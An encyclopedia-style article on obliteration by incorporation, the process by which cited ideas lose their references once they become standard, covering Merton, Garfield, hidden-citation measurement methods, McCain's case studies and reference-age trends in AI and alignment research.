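# Obliteration by incorporation and the uncredited absorption of AI alignment ideas

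## What obliteration by incorporation is

Obliteration by incorporation occurs when an idea becomes common knowledge and authors stop citing the publication that introduced it, though they go on using the idea, often more than before. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1910–2003) named the process, and Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, made it known to people who count citations. General relativity is a standard example, since physicists write about it constantly but seldom cite the four-page 1915 paper in which Albert Einstein published its field equations.

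### What a citation does

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton gave the scholarly reference two functions. Its practical function is to direct readers to the source, where they can check the claim and perhaps find material that the citing author did not use. Its symbolic function is to give the source's author a small portion of recognition from peers. Merton observed that scientists make a discovery their own by publishing it, which means giving it away, and that in return, colleagues who use it acknowledge where they got it. In his account, money, promotion and access to staff and equipment all derive from that recognition.

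Merton described failure to cite a text one has drawn on as plagiary, a kind of theft. Obliteration fits this description poorly, because physicists use general relativity every day without citing Einstein and are not accused of stealing it.

*Citations* (Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2016) traces a long dispute in sociology between Merton's followers, who treat a citation as a reward, and critics, who look at what authors are trying to achieve when they cite. One of the critics, Nigel Gilbert, studied referencing in 1977 as a technique of persuasion. If Gilbert was right, obliteration is much less puzzling, because an author doesn't need to persuade anyone of general relativity and so has little reason to cite a source for it.

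Once an index collects references, people can count them and use the count as a measure of influence. Leydesdorff and colleagues note the growing use of such indicators to evaluate individuals, research groups, universities and nations. Garfield, in *Citation Indexes for Retrieval and Research Evaluation*, listed faculty evaluation, the assessment of graduate programmes and the work of granting agencies among the meanings of "research evaluation". The practice dates from at least the 1970s. Aaronson's 1975 article on citations, *The Footnotes of Science*, opens with a job dispute involving an assistant professor of biochemistry whose university told her in October 1971 that her employment would soon end.

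Citation counts have faults unrelated to obliteration. Merton quoted the case of two papers by the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby, published back to back in the same issue of a journal. The first described a method and the second applied it. Lewontin and Hubby had done all of the work together and took turns as senior author, yet the paper with Lewontin as senior author drew about 525 citations and the other about 310. They attributed the difference to Lewontin already being well known to the population geneticists who read the papers. So even a complete list of references would be only a rough guide to who deserves credit, and obliteration adds further error.

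### Merton in 1968, Garfield in 1975

Merton first discussed obliteration by incorporation in print in the 1968 enlarged edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*. As an idea becomes part of canonical knowledge, people forget its sources, until only a few know where it came from. Merton's discussion is in the opening chapter, which separates the history of sociological theory from the theory that sociologists currently use. This separation helps to explain the process, because students can learn a discovery from a textbook of current theory and leave the discoverer's name to historians. Merton thought this happened much more in the highly codified natural sciences than in the social sciences.

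Twenty years later Merton gave a compact definition of obliteration by incorporation, which he abbreviated as OBI. An idea, method or finding loses its source when the field absorbs it, with no name attached, into "current canonical knowledge." The definition covers laboratory techniques and single results as well as theories. It applies only when the source goes missing because everyone in the field is expected to know the content, so it excludes references that an author omits out of carelessness or malice.

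Reference works disagree about whether the idea dates from 1949, when Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* was first published, or from the 1968 edition. Sociologiac's *Social Theory and Social Structure Robert K Merton* (2025), a web page that reproduces the table of contents and the 1968 preface, lists obliteration by incorporation among the concepts the book introduced, without separating the editions. The preface largely settles the question, because in it Merton thanks the National Science Foundation, which was not created until 1950, for a grant towards "these introductory chapters". He also cited pages 25–38 of the 1968 edition, and no earlier one, for the first of his short discussions of the subject. The idea therefore first appeared in print in 1968, though Merton may have talked about it sooner, since he tended to try ideas out in lectures for years before publishing them.

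Garfield's essay "The Obliteration Phenomenon" came out on 22 December 1975 in *Current Contents*, a weekly where Garfield had a regular column. Its full title also mentions "the advantage of being obliterated". The subject mattered to Garfield professionally because a citation index records only references, so it misses an idea that everybody uses and nobody cites. The column reached working scientists and librarians who had no reason to read a treatise on sociological theory, which is probably why people sometimes credit Garfield with the whole idea.

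Merton's other work has had a similar fate. Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, observes that many of the concepts Merton coined passed into everyday speech, and that many of his scholarly contributions became part of ordinary sociological practice and were no longer credited to him. For example, Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", but hardly anyone who uses it now cites him.

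### Explicit, indirect, implicit and hidden citations

To study missing references, researchers usually search for a phrase associated with the idea. A catchphrase is a word or phrase that experts associate with one particular idea and its source work, the publication or small set of publications that introduced it. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2024) gives "quantum discord" as a good catchphrase, because specialists immediately associate it with a particular 2001 paper. "Quantum mechanics" is a bad one because it is too broad to identify any single paper.

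Suppose that an astronomer writes an article on black holes and uses the phrase "general relativity". There are three things the astronomer might do about a reference:

- Cite Einstein's 1915 paper. This is an explicit citation.
- Cite something else, such as a textbook, a review or a later application of the theory. This is an indirect citation.
- Cite nothing at that point, on the assumption that readers know what general relativity is. This is an implicit citation.

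A hidden citation is the use of a catchphrase in a paper that does not cite the source work, so the term covers both indirect and implicit citations. Usage in the literature is looser. Meng and colleagues, in their large-scale study of hidden citations, first give "implicit", "indirect" and "informal" as synonyms for "hidden", and only later use the first two for separate cases. The distinction matters because a reader can often trace an indirect citation to its source. If an astronomer cites a textbook instead of Einstein, for example, the textbook very likely cites Einstein. An implicit citation gives the reader no reference to follow, only the catchphrase itself.

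Meng and colleagues report that papers on general relativity rarely cite the 1915 work. An older count by Marx and Cardona, in *The citation impact outside references*, gives some idea of the scale. Between 1900 and the end of 2005, a little over 18,000 papers cited any work by Einstein, while almost 80,000 papers in one database and more than 120,000 in another had "Einstein", "relativity" or "relativistic" in their titles, abstracts or keywords.

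Those figures do not show how often authors omit references they should include. "Relativistic" is a common adjective, and a chemist who applies a relativistic correction to the energy of an electron may have no reason to cite Einstein. The count of citing papers also covers everything Einstein wrote, including his work on quantum theory and statistical mechanics, and it comes from a different index. Still, the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the search terms introduced a fairly large error.

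### Honour or distortion

According to Meng and colleagues, Merton believed that such citations are the highest level of acknowledgement, "a badge of honor", rather than an injury. A scientist whose result every student learns has had more effect than one whose paper is often cited. *Measuring the evaluation and impact of scientific works and their authors* (2013) applies the same reasoning to named laws and constants. Writing "Schrödinger equation" is surely a greater tribute than an ordinary reference to one of Schrödinger's papers, although nobody has a way to measure how much greater.

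This is also how Merton explained why nobody accuses physicists of stealing from Einstein. He argued that many apparent failures to acknowledge a debt do give credit, because the references, "however tacit, are evident to knowing peers," though only to them.

That is true for Einstein, but less so for less famous sources. It is also hard to reconcile with Merton's own remark that only a few people stay aware of where an absorbed idea came from, since only those few can recognize the tacit credit. Recognition depends largely on whether the discoverer's name survives in the phrase. Marx and Cardona use density functional theory as their example of a method that does not carry its creators' names. It is a way of calculating the electronic structure of molecules and solids, and Walter Kohn won a share of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on it. Older specialists know who created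 it, but a student who learns the method from a software manual cannot tell from its name.

People who evaluate research have a different complaint. Meng and colleagues point out that human readers can see hidden citations, but the statistical tools that institutions use to apportion credit can't detect them. Meng and colleagues call the result a systematic distortion that reduces the measured impact of the discoveries that define scientific progress.

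Merton and the evaluators can both be right about the same paper, because Merton had in mind a reader who belongs to the field, while the evaluators are thinking of a committee that doesn't and so looks at the citation count. The distortion does harm only where somebody relies on that count, so Einstein loses nothing, but a mid-career researcher whose technique has become routine might lose a lot. Merton's own theory, however, reveals a weakness in his position. If all the other rewards of science come from peer recognition, and institutions now judge that recognition by citation counts, then tacit recognition no longer leads to jobs and grants as it should.

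### AI alignment and the limits of the term

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their developers and users intend, and to keep doing so as the systems become more capable. The field is young, and its ideas appear in conference papers, preprints, posts on internet forums such as LessWrong, and AI companies' reports on their own models. This makes its influence hard to measure by counting citations. In *Citation Indexes for Retrieval and Research Evaluation*, Garfield agreed with Cornelius Le Pair that citation analysis is a fair tool for fields that communicate mainly through journals and other serials. Alignment only partly meets that condition. The Science Citation Index, as Marx and Cardona described it in the mid-2000s, took its references from about 6,000 journals. Such an index can register a journal article that cites a forum post, but a forum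 post or company report that builds on a journal article adds nothing to the article's count. Newer indexes cover preprints and many more conferences, but they still mostly miss the forums.

Three ideas from alignment research are prominent enough to show whether obliteration has happened there. The first is learning rewards from human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when applied to language models. People judge which of two outputs is better, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The second is Goodhart-style overoptimization, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which means pushing a measured proxy, such as a reward model's score, so far that results on the real goal get worse. The third is red-teaming, which means looking for a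 system's failures by acting as an adversary.

A missing reference to the source of one of these ideas would not by itself show obliteration, because authors omit references for many other reasons. In The Scientist (2002), Garfield recalled his essays on "citation amnesia" and "bibliographic negligence", and added cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, in which people mistake a forgotten memory of someone else's idea for a new thought of their own. He also cited John Martyn's survey of some 650 British scientists, 22% of whom had missed relevant information that would have saved them time, money or work. Those scientists could hardly have cited what they had not found, though Martyn did not measure how many others knew the literature and deliberately ignored it.

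Obliteration is one kind of uncredited absorption, which is taking up an idea without crediting its source. Uncredited absorption includes plagiarism, forgetting and carelessness, as well as ideas whose source nobody ever cited. It does not include independent rediscovery. Marx and Cardona describe an approximation in quantum mechanics named with the initials of Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin, who developed it in 1926. The mathematician Harold Jeffreys had published a general method of the same kind in 1924 and often goes without proper credit, but the three physicists were apparently unaware of his work, so they had absorbed nothing from it.

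Obliteration by incorporation requires more evidence than uncredited absorption. Authors must once have cited the source work, the idea must have become common knowledge in the field, and authors must have stopped citing the source for that reason while still using the idea. If a company report takes an idea from a forum post that no one has ever cited, that is only uncredited absorption.

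## How a standard idea loses its references

References to a standard idea usually disappear in stages. At first, authors who use the idea cite the publication that introduced it, partly because many readers would otherwise not know what they meant. In 1978 Henry Small, an information scientist who worked with Garfield, described how a paper becomes a "concept symbol", a conventional sign for one idea, when many authors cite it for much the same statement. For example, a chemist who cites a famous methods paper is usually referring only to the method.

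Once an idea has a name, the reference becomes nearly redundant. "Focus group" identifies a research method as precisely as a reference to its inventors does, and takes up less room. An author can drop the reference without making the sentence harder to follow.

In a 1987 article, Merton proposed a motive for dropping the reference. He revised the article in 1990 to introduce a new edition of one of his books, and a Catalan journal later published a translation, *Introducció a la segona edició de The Focused Interview* (2011). In his account, the people who use an idea at first know its source and identify it. Those who know the source best come to assume that their readers know it too, and they leave the reference out to avoid stating the obvious or insulting anyone's learning. Readers who first meet the idea in such a text can't see that its author learned it elsewhere, so they cite that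 author in their own papers. In a 1965 book, Merton had called this the palimpsestic syndrome, after manuscripts on which a scribe has erased an old text and written a new one over it.

The expert who drops the reference knows the source, but the student who cites the wrong author may never have heard of it. Merton's sequence ends with the wrong author getting credit, but the process can repeat. The textbook that replaced the source becomes familiar, experts stop citing it too, and eventually authors cite nobody.

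Authors may also omit references to save space. Many medical journals limit the number of references, and *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this leads authors to keep recent studies at the expense of foundational ones. Lack of space is a poor explanation in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the main NLP conferences began to allow extra pages for references in 2008 and 2009, and that reference lists have grown much longer since.

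### Merton and the focus group

Merton suspected that some of his own work had been obliterated, including his work behind the focus group, in which a researcher brings a few people together to discuss something such as a product or a film. The method goes back to an evening in November 1941, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld took Merton to a radio studio after dinner. About a dozen people were listening to a recorded programme, pressing a red button for what they disliked and a green one for what they liked. An assistant then asked them why. Merton said he thought the assistant was steering the answers, and Lazarsfeld asked him to show them how to do it.

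During the Second World War, Merton interviewed groups of soldiers about army training films. He and Patricia Kendall described the technique in a 1946 article and, with Marjorie Fiske, in a 1956 book, *The Focused Interview*, which sold a few thousand copies and went out of print. Lazarsfeld's students and co-workers meanwhile took group interviews into advertising and marketing, where they became the main qualitative method. Social scientists largely ignored group interviews until 1984, when David Morgan and Margaret Spanish presented focus groups to sociologists as a new method that marketing researchers had invented.

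In his 1987 article, Merton offered obliteration only as a hypothesis. He admitted that he couldn't tell how far it applied without research, and suggested that somebody analyse the citations. Some of the evidence in his own files points the other way, because it shows that at least some market researchers still knew where the method came from. In 1976 a market research firm asked whether it could reprint the manual he had written with Fiske and Kendall, because colleagues who were recommended it could never find a copy. A marketing book of the same year quoted the three of them on what defines a focus group.

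More than thirty years later, one of the two sociologists who had made the mistake did the citation analysis. In *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, Morgan (2021) searched the Social Sciences Citation Index for every article that cited the 1946 paper, the book in either edition, the typescripts that preceded it, or the 1987 article. From 1946 to 1986, Merton's work on the subject drew about four citations a year, and the rate did not rise when the book came out. That figure may overstate the interest in groups, because the early work also dealt with interviewing people one at a time. After 1990 the citations rose steeply. Morgan concluded that this was essentially the reverse of obliteration, since Merton received little acknowledgement for nearly fifty years and then a great deal. Merton had helped bring about the change with the 1987 article and the new edition of the book,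 and three textbooks published between 1986 and 1990 also gave him prominent credit.

References to the textbooks later declined. These were practical guides, so a researcher could learn the method from one and cite it to justify the procedure. Morgan compared the number of articles that mentioned focus groups in the title, abstract or keywords with the number that cited one of the leading guides. The share citing one fell from more than 70% in the earliest five-year period to less than 25% in the latest. Morgan took the comparison from the information scientist Katherine McCain, who treats such a decline as a classic sign of obliteration.

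Citation counts for individual books fit Merton's account of how credit passes to the teacher. Between 1989 and 2019, Richard Krueger's 1988 guide was cited 5,229 times and Morgan's own guide 3,222 times, while *The Focused Interview* was cited 431 times.

Morgan counted only citations to a fixed list of books, so his percentages don't distinguish an author who cited another guide, or a journal article about the method, from one who cited nothing. Part of the fall probably comes from authors switching to works not on the list. For that to explain the whole fall, about 45% of recent articles would have to cite one of those works and none of the listed books, which seems unlikely.

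### Three tests for obliteration

The case suggests three tests for obliteration that a researcher can check by counting: authors once cited the source when they used the idea, they use the idea at least as much as before, and the citation rate per mention has fallen. This rate, written p(cite|mention), is the share of papers using the catchphrase that also cite the source work.

A citation count can't replace the citation rate, because the count can rise while the rate falls. If 100 papers a year mention an idea and 70 of them cite its source, and thirty years later 10,000 papers a year mention it and 2,500 cite the source, citations have grown almost 36-fold but the rate has dropped from 70% to 25%. Citations of the focus-group textbooks likewise kept growing while the share of articles citing them shrank.

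Morgan's argument about Merton therefore needs a small correction. A steep rise in citations can't by itself rule out obliteration, because citations to the textbooks rose too. Merton's work is not a case of obliteration because, even in the early decades, there was never a time when social scientists used focus groups widely and routinely cited him for them.

Three other explanations for missing references each fail at least one of the tests:

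| Explanation | Did authors once cite the source for the idea? | Do they still use the idea? | Has the citation rate per mention fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliteration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neglect | No | Perhaps | No, it was always low |
| Delayed recognition | Not for many years | Yes, more than before | No, it usually rises |
| Abandonment | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

Neglect is the simplest to exclude, because the source has no references to lose.

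Morgan describes Merton's case as delayed recognition, in which a paper goes almost uncited for years and then its citations climb. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) reviews two sets of numerical criteria for it. In 1990, Garfield required ten citations or fewer by age ten and a tenfold increase by age twenty. Anthony van Raan, who named such papers "sleeping beauties" in 2004, allowed them at most two citations a year on average while they slept, and later required more than five a year once they woke. Merton's work follows the general pattern, but at four citations a year it was cited too often to meet either set of criteria. Those four citations were, however, spread over several publications.

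Real sleeping beauties seem uncommon. Mir and Ausloos recount that Garfield and Wolfgang Glänzel examined about half a million papers from the 1980 index and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Mir and Ausloos then applied the criteria to Garfield's own 1980 paper about delayed recognition. Excluding Garfield's many self-citations, it received 10 citations in its first 25 years and 20 in the four years from 2007. They consider it a clear case, though five citations a year is just short of van Raan's later threshold.

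Both sets of criteria are based on citations alone, not mentions. This is a serious gap, because an idea can be in daily use while its source paper is rarely cited. Marketing researchers ran focus groups throughout the decades in which sociologists hardly noticed Merton's work on them. Applying the three tests therefore requires counting mentions as well, within one field at a time, since a method can be common knowledge in marketing but new to sociology.

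Citations fall whether an idea is abandoned or obliterated by incorporation. Counting mentions helps distinguish the two, because authors who abandon an idea also stop naming it. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) describe how NLP researchers long relied on measures from the early 2000s to score system output, then moved quickly to much better ones in the late 2010s. Researchers who no longer use an old measure have no reason to cite the paper that proposed it. Citations per mention might even rise if the few authors who still discuss the measure are careful about its history.

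### Younger reference lists in AI research

A general preference for recent references is harder to exclude, because it can pass all three tests. If authors in a field increasingly cite only the last few years' work, every older source loses references, including the sources of ideas that everybody still uses. References in AI research have become much younger since the mid-2010s, so this preference is the main alternative explanation to obliteration in that field.

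Researchers measure the trend by subtracting each cited work's publication year from the citing paper's. A 2020 paper that cites one work from 2010 and another from 2000 has a mean reference age of 15 years. Researchers then average these means across all the field's papers from a given year.

Singh and colleagues measured the age of the references in about 71,500 NLP papers. About 62% of the cited works came from the five years before the citing paper. The share that was at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014 and then fell to about 17.5% in 2021, a reversal they attribute largely to the rise of deep neural networks. They worry about "citational amnesia", a failure to cite enough relevant good work that is more than a few years old. They concede that they can't measure this directly, since it takes an expert to judge what is good, relevant or enough, so they measured age instead.

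The share of references to older work fell from 30% to 17.5% mostly because papers cited more recent work. The average paper in 2021 had about 42% more references than in 2014, and these figures imply that it cited only about a sixth fewer older works.

Nguyen and Eger then asked whether NLP was unusual. They compared the reference lists of about 300,000 preprints posted between 2013 and 2022 in 15 fields. Across four AI subfields, the average age of references fell from above 12 years to below 7. In NLP alone, it fell from 10.9 years to 6.15. Four other areas of computer science showed little change on average, and references grew older in several fields outside computing. In particle physics, their mean age rose from 10.3 years to 13.7.

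Data from one unusual year exaggerates the headline figure for AI. In the general artificial intelligence category, the mean age dropped from 17.6 years in 2013 to 12.2 in 2014 while the number of submissions halved, so the 2013 batch was probably unrepresentative. Measured from 2014, the average for the four subfields still falls by about a third, from about 10.3 years to 6.7.

Nguyen and Eger think the trend is a natural result of growth, not a bias. NLP submissions in their data rose about 32-fold over the decade, and in a literature growing that fast, most citable work is new. New methods also displace old ones sooner. They also found that the references an automatic classifier judged most influential on a paper were on average 0.8 years younger than the rest. This suggests that AI researchers do build mainly on recent work, rather than just citing it.

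Wahle and colleagues disagree about the cause. They sampled a database of about 240 million papers from 1980 to 2023 and found that many fields had begun to cite less old work, with the largest decline in NLP. To test whether growth was responsible, they divided the mean age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the decline remained. This adjustment can't settle the question. If growth makes references younger, a correction should raise the mean age for the years with the most papers, but dividing by a larger number lowers it. Their correlations are better evidence that growth alone doesn't determine the age of references. In computer science, more papers went with older references between 2000 and 2010, and with younger ones between 2010 and 2020.

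Whichever side is right, studies of reference age can't identify obliteration, because they examine only the references that authors include. A paper with nine three-year-old references and one 23-year-old reference has a mean reference age of five years. If the author leaves out the oldest, the mean falls to three years, whether the author forgot the old work or thought it too famous to cite. Some of what Singh and colleagues call amnesia could therefore be obliteration.

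One can distinguish obliteration from a preference for recent references by comparing the source work with other papers of the same age in the same field. A preference for recent references depends on dates, so it should affect all of these papers about equally. Obliteration depends on what has become common knowledge, so it should push the citation rate per mention for a standard idea well below the rate for an equally old idea that only specialists know. Matching the ages is essential even if the preference for recent papers has stopped growing, as it may have done in NLP, where the mean age of references hardly changed between 2020 and 2022. Even a constant preference would reduce citations to a source as it ages.

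What authors cite in place of the source can also help distinguish obliteration from a preference for recent work. An author who prefers recent work will replace an old reference with a newer one, whereas an author who thinks the idea needs no support will cite nothing. A newer reference is ambiguous, because the author might instead be crediting the person who taught them the idea, as in Merton's account. A mention with no reference is better evidence of obliteration.

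A preference for recent work explains very little of the decline in citations to the focus group guides. Wahle and colleagues found that the share of older references in the social sciences kept rising until about 2018, so through nearly all of the period Morgan studied, social scientists were citing more old work in general while a shrinking share of those who mentioned focus groups cited the guides. In AI, however, reference lists were shifting toward newer work while some of the field's ideas were becoming standard. A falling citation rate per mention is therefore weak evidence of obliteration in AI until someone compares it with the rate for other papers of the same age.

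## Counting the missing references to one idea

To measure an idea's citation rate per mention, a researcher has to find the papers that use its catchphrase and check what each one cites. Before Meng and colleagues automated this across a whole literature, researchers did it by hand, one idea at a time. Counting by hand is slow, but it lets the researcher read each mention and judge whether a reference belongs to it.

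### The procedure

The count takes five steps:

1. Choose the catchphrase and its variants. Some authors write "boundedly rational" and never "bounded rationality", so a search for only one of them loses papers.
2. Fix the list of source works. It may contain one paper, several, or everything the originator wrote on the subject.
3. Collect the papers that use the phrase, by searching either database records, which contain the title, abstract and keywords, or the full text.
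4. Read each use of the phrase and note which reference, if any, the author attached to it. Discard papers that use the phrase in another sense.
5. Sort each paper as an explicit, indirect or implicit citation.

An author who uses a phrase ten times usually adds a reference only once. A sensible rule is therefore to classify a paper as explicit if any use of the phrase has a reference to the source, and as implicit only if no use has any reference.

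The sorted papers give two obliteration rates, which McCain (2015), in *Mining full-text journal articles to assess obliteration by incorporation*, calls strict and lenient:

strict rate = (indirect + implicit) ÷ (explicit + indirect + implicit)

lenient rate = implicit ÷ (explicit + indirect + implicit)

Suppose 200 papers use a phrase. Of these, 80 cite its source, 70 cite another work instead and 50 cite nothing. The strict rate is (70 + 50) ÷ 200, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. The citation rate per mention is 40%, and the strict rate is 100% minus that figure. The gap between the strict and lenient rates, 35 percentage points, is the share of papers that cite another work.

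Neither rate covers a paper that describes the idea in its own words, because a search for the phrase won't find it.

### Nash equilibria and evolutionarily stable strategies

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. McCain (2011), in *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation*, collected almost 5,300 database records from 1950 to 2008 for publications that used the phrase, cited at least one of two papers by John Nash, or both. Implicit citations, which use the phrase without citing either paper, became more common over time and made up a fairly steady 60% to 70% of each year's total in the period's last decade, though the level varied by subject.

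That study uses "implicit" more broadly than the formulas above, to cover any record that has the phrase but cites neither of Nash's papers, even if it cites a textbook instead. The figure is therefore closer to a strict rate than to a lenient one. It probably understates the strict rate, because the total includes publications that cite Nash without using the phrase. Adding 40 such papers to the 200 in the invented example would lower the share without a reference to the source from 60% to 50%.

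Half of the records dated from 2002 or later, which McCain took as a sign of delayed recognition. As with the focus-group textbooks, citations to Nash could rise even while most publications that used the phrase did not cite him.

The long-term rise in implicit citations is less certain than the recent level. Web of Science, one of the databases McCain searched, has few abstracts from before 1991, so a phrase search of older articles covers little more than their titles. It does list their references, so a search will find an old article that cites Nash but miss one that mentions the equilibrium only in its abstract and doesn't cite him. This makes early authors look more likely to cite Nash than they were. McCain also used subject databases, which may have corrected some of this.

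McCain (2012), in *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, examined how much the result changes when somebody reads the mentions. She studied the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategy", which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1970s. Once nearly all of a population follows such a strategy, natural selection keeps rare alternatives from spreading. McCain found 1,040 articles with some form of the phrase, 72% of them in life sciences journals.

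McCain first used database records to count the articles that had no relevant work by Maynard Smith in their reference lists. Their share generally rose to a peak of 62% in 2002, then dropped and recovered to 53% in 2008. McCain then looked at the text around the phrase and counted only articles that gave no reference for it. These percentages were lower and had no clear pattern over time.

McCain changed both where to look for credit and what counted as credit, and the two changes affect the count of omissions in opposite directions. Reading the text raises the count because it reveals articles that cite Maynard Smith for some other point but give no reference for the phrase. Accepting a reference to anyone lowers it. If both counts covered the same articles, McCain's lower count means that more articles credited someone else for the phrase than cited Maynard Smith only for another point.

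A record-level count can miss an uncredited idea when a paper cites the idea's source for something else. In 1970 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that when a paper R mentions an earlier paper C in a footnote, R gives a "reference" and C receives a "citation". Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar drew the same distinction in 1974, using the same two letters, and did not cite Price for it. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026), which tests the language model GPT-5 as a reader of citations, notes that they credited Price heavily elsewhere in their paper, for instance on the exponential growth of science. A record-level count would find Price in the reference list and miss the omission, which someone could find by reading the definition.

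### Bounded rationality in full text

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in an argument against the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted a theory of rational choice for agents with limited information and limited capacity to process it.

In *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database*, McCain (2014) searched JSTOR, a full-text digital library of journals from many disciplines, and found 3,707 articles containing "bounded rationality" or "boundedly rational". McCain analysed a sample of one in ten and, separately, all the articles from economics journals. In the sample, the yearly share of implicit citations between 1992 and 2009 ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 33% and no discernible trend. In economics it stayed closer to 40%. These rates are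 lenient because McCain counted indirect citations separately from implicit ones.

Much of the variation from 0% to 70% is probably chance. McCain's 2013 conference paper on the same data reports a sample of 364 articles, about 80% of which had the phrase in the body of the text. That leaves roughly 290 articles, or at most about 16 a year on average. If the true rate were 33% every year, samples of 16 would still commonly give rates from about 12% to 56%, and years with fewer articles would vary more. The steadier figures for economics fit this explanation, since McCain used every article there instead of one in ten. A sample this small could also hide a moderate trend.

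The 2015 study applied both rates to two of Simon's terms in economics, management and psychology, using articles from 1987 to 2011. The other term was "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. For bounded rationality, McCain found the highest rates in economics, where the strict rate was 82% and the lenient rate 43%. Economics also had the highest strict rate for satisficing, at 64%, but the lenient rate was about 30% in all three fields. Subtraction gives the three kinds of citation in economics:

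| Phrase | Cite Simon | Cite another work | Cite nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| Satisficing | 36% | about 34% | about 30% |

Nearly half of the economics articles that did not credit Simon for bounded rationality credited somebody else, as did slightly more than half of those that did not credit him for satisficing. Much of the credit that Simon appears to lose therefore goes to other authors instead of disappearing.

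McCain found that in both JSTOR data sets, a large proportion of the indirect citations were to works that themselves cited Simon. An ordinary citation count still credits only the intermediate work. The strict rate is therefore a better measure of how much a citation count misses, while the lenient rate is closer to the share of papers that give readers no way to trace the idea back to Simon.

Some of the indirect citations may not be diverted credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of accounts of effective behaviour. An economist who uses the term for a particular recent model should presumably cite that model. This may be one reason the strict rate is higher for bounded rationality than for satisficing, an odder word with a narrower meaning.

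Even a perfectly measured strict rate would not be an error rate. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) points out that fields may follow different but equally justifiable citation practices. Economists who leave Simon out more often than psychologists do may simply expect their readers to need less help with the term.

A high rate of missing references also doesn't establish obliteration, which requires the citation rate per mention to have fallen. The clearest upward trend in missing references, for evolutionarily stable strategies, appeared only at record level. The JSTOR sample has no visible trend, and it begins 35 years after Simon introduced the term, so authors might have stopped citing him before 1992. McCain's counts show that a large share of authors use these phrases without crediting the source, but they are much weaker evidence of when authors stopped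 citing it, or whether most ever did.

### Records or full text

More than 90% of the JSTOR articles in McCain's sample did not have the phrase in their record fields, so an ordinary database search would have missed them. McCain reported in 2013 that implicit citations were also significantly more common in these articles. A record search would therefore have missed more than 90% of the implicit citations.

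An author who puts "bounded rationality" in a title or abstract is usually writing about the idea and will probably discuss where it came from. An author who mentions it once in the body text has less reason to. Record searches therefore select the authors who are most likely to cite the source, which can make obliteration look rarer than it is. The record-level figures for Nash and Maynard Smith are still high, partly because those counts treat every indirect citation as a missing one.

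Full-text searches have the opposite problem of retrieving papers that never use the phrase in their own text. An article that cites a book called *Models of Bounded Rationality* has the words in its bibliography even if its argument has nothing to do with them. About a fifth of the articles in the JSTOR sample had the phrase only in the reference list. In the 2015 study, McCain found that 62% of the psychology articles on bounded rationality were retrieved only because of a title in the bibliography. An automatic count that included these articles would classify many of them as hidden citations, even though they never used the phrase in a way that needed a reference.

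The choice of database also affects which fields and languages the count covers. JSTOR had few psychology journals, so the 2014 results are weak evidence about psychologists. Lyu and Li (2024), in *The Measurement of the "Obliteration by Incorporation" Phenomenon*, searched a Chinese database as well as JSTOR for "Matthew effect", Merton's name for the tendency of famous scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. They sorted the uses as explicit, indirect and implicit, and found that citing behaviour varied with language, document type and time. A rate from English-language journals may not hold for the same idea elsewhere.

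### The phrase and the source list

If a search phrase is too broad, some authors will use it to mean something else, and the count will wrongly treat them as having omitted a reference. To avoid this, Meng and colleagues accept a phrase only if they are confident that at least 95% of its occurrences belong to a single topic. A phrase that is too narrow leaves out authors who use another name for the idea, and they may cite its source at a different rate.

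A phrase that includes the originator's name is easy to search for, but counting its uses can overstate the number of missing references. *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* reports that 1,150 records in Google Scholar mention the "Keeling curve", the graph of rising carbon dioxide that the chemist Charles David Keeling began in 1958. That total includes works that cite Keeling. Even a count that left them out could be too high, because the curve gains new data every year and an author might reasonably cite the latest measurements instead of Keeling's early papers.

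Deciding which works count as the source can be just as difficult. Simon set out the idea of bounded rationality in a 1955 article, but according to Competition Policy International, the term first appeared in his 1957 book *Models of Man*. If only the article counted, papers that cite only the book would be recorded as leaving Simon out. McCain avoided this in the 2015 study by accepting a reference to any of Simon's works. For evolutionarily stable strategies, Sigmund's *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability* traces the new field to a 1974 paper by Maynard Smith, but Maynard Smith and George Price had already used the term in *Nature* in 1973. McCain accepted a small set of Maynard Smith's publications.

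Choosing the source by formula does not remove the difficulty. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) compares three rules for identifying the work that introduced a concept. The first picks the paper on which citations from users of the term are most concentrated, and the second picks the top five such papers. The third picks the earliest paper that contains the term and later received at least three citations from papers that also contain it. The first two rules assume that authors who adopt a concept keep citing the paper that introduced it, but in a case of obliteration they stop, so a popular review could outscore the real source. The third rule would miss Simon's 1955 article because the article doesn't contain the term.

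A longer source list lowers the strict rate or leaves it unchanged, so Meng and colleagues set a much looser standard for sources than for phrases, admitting any paper that accounts for at least 5% of a topic's citation contexts. But they exclude books and reviews, which would remove *Models of Man*.

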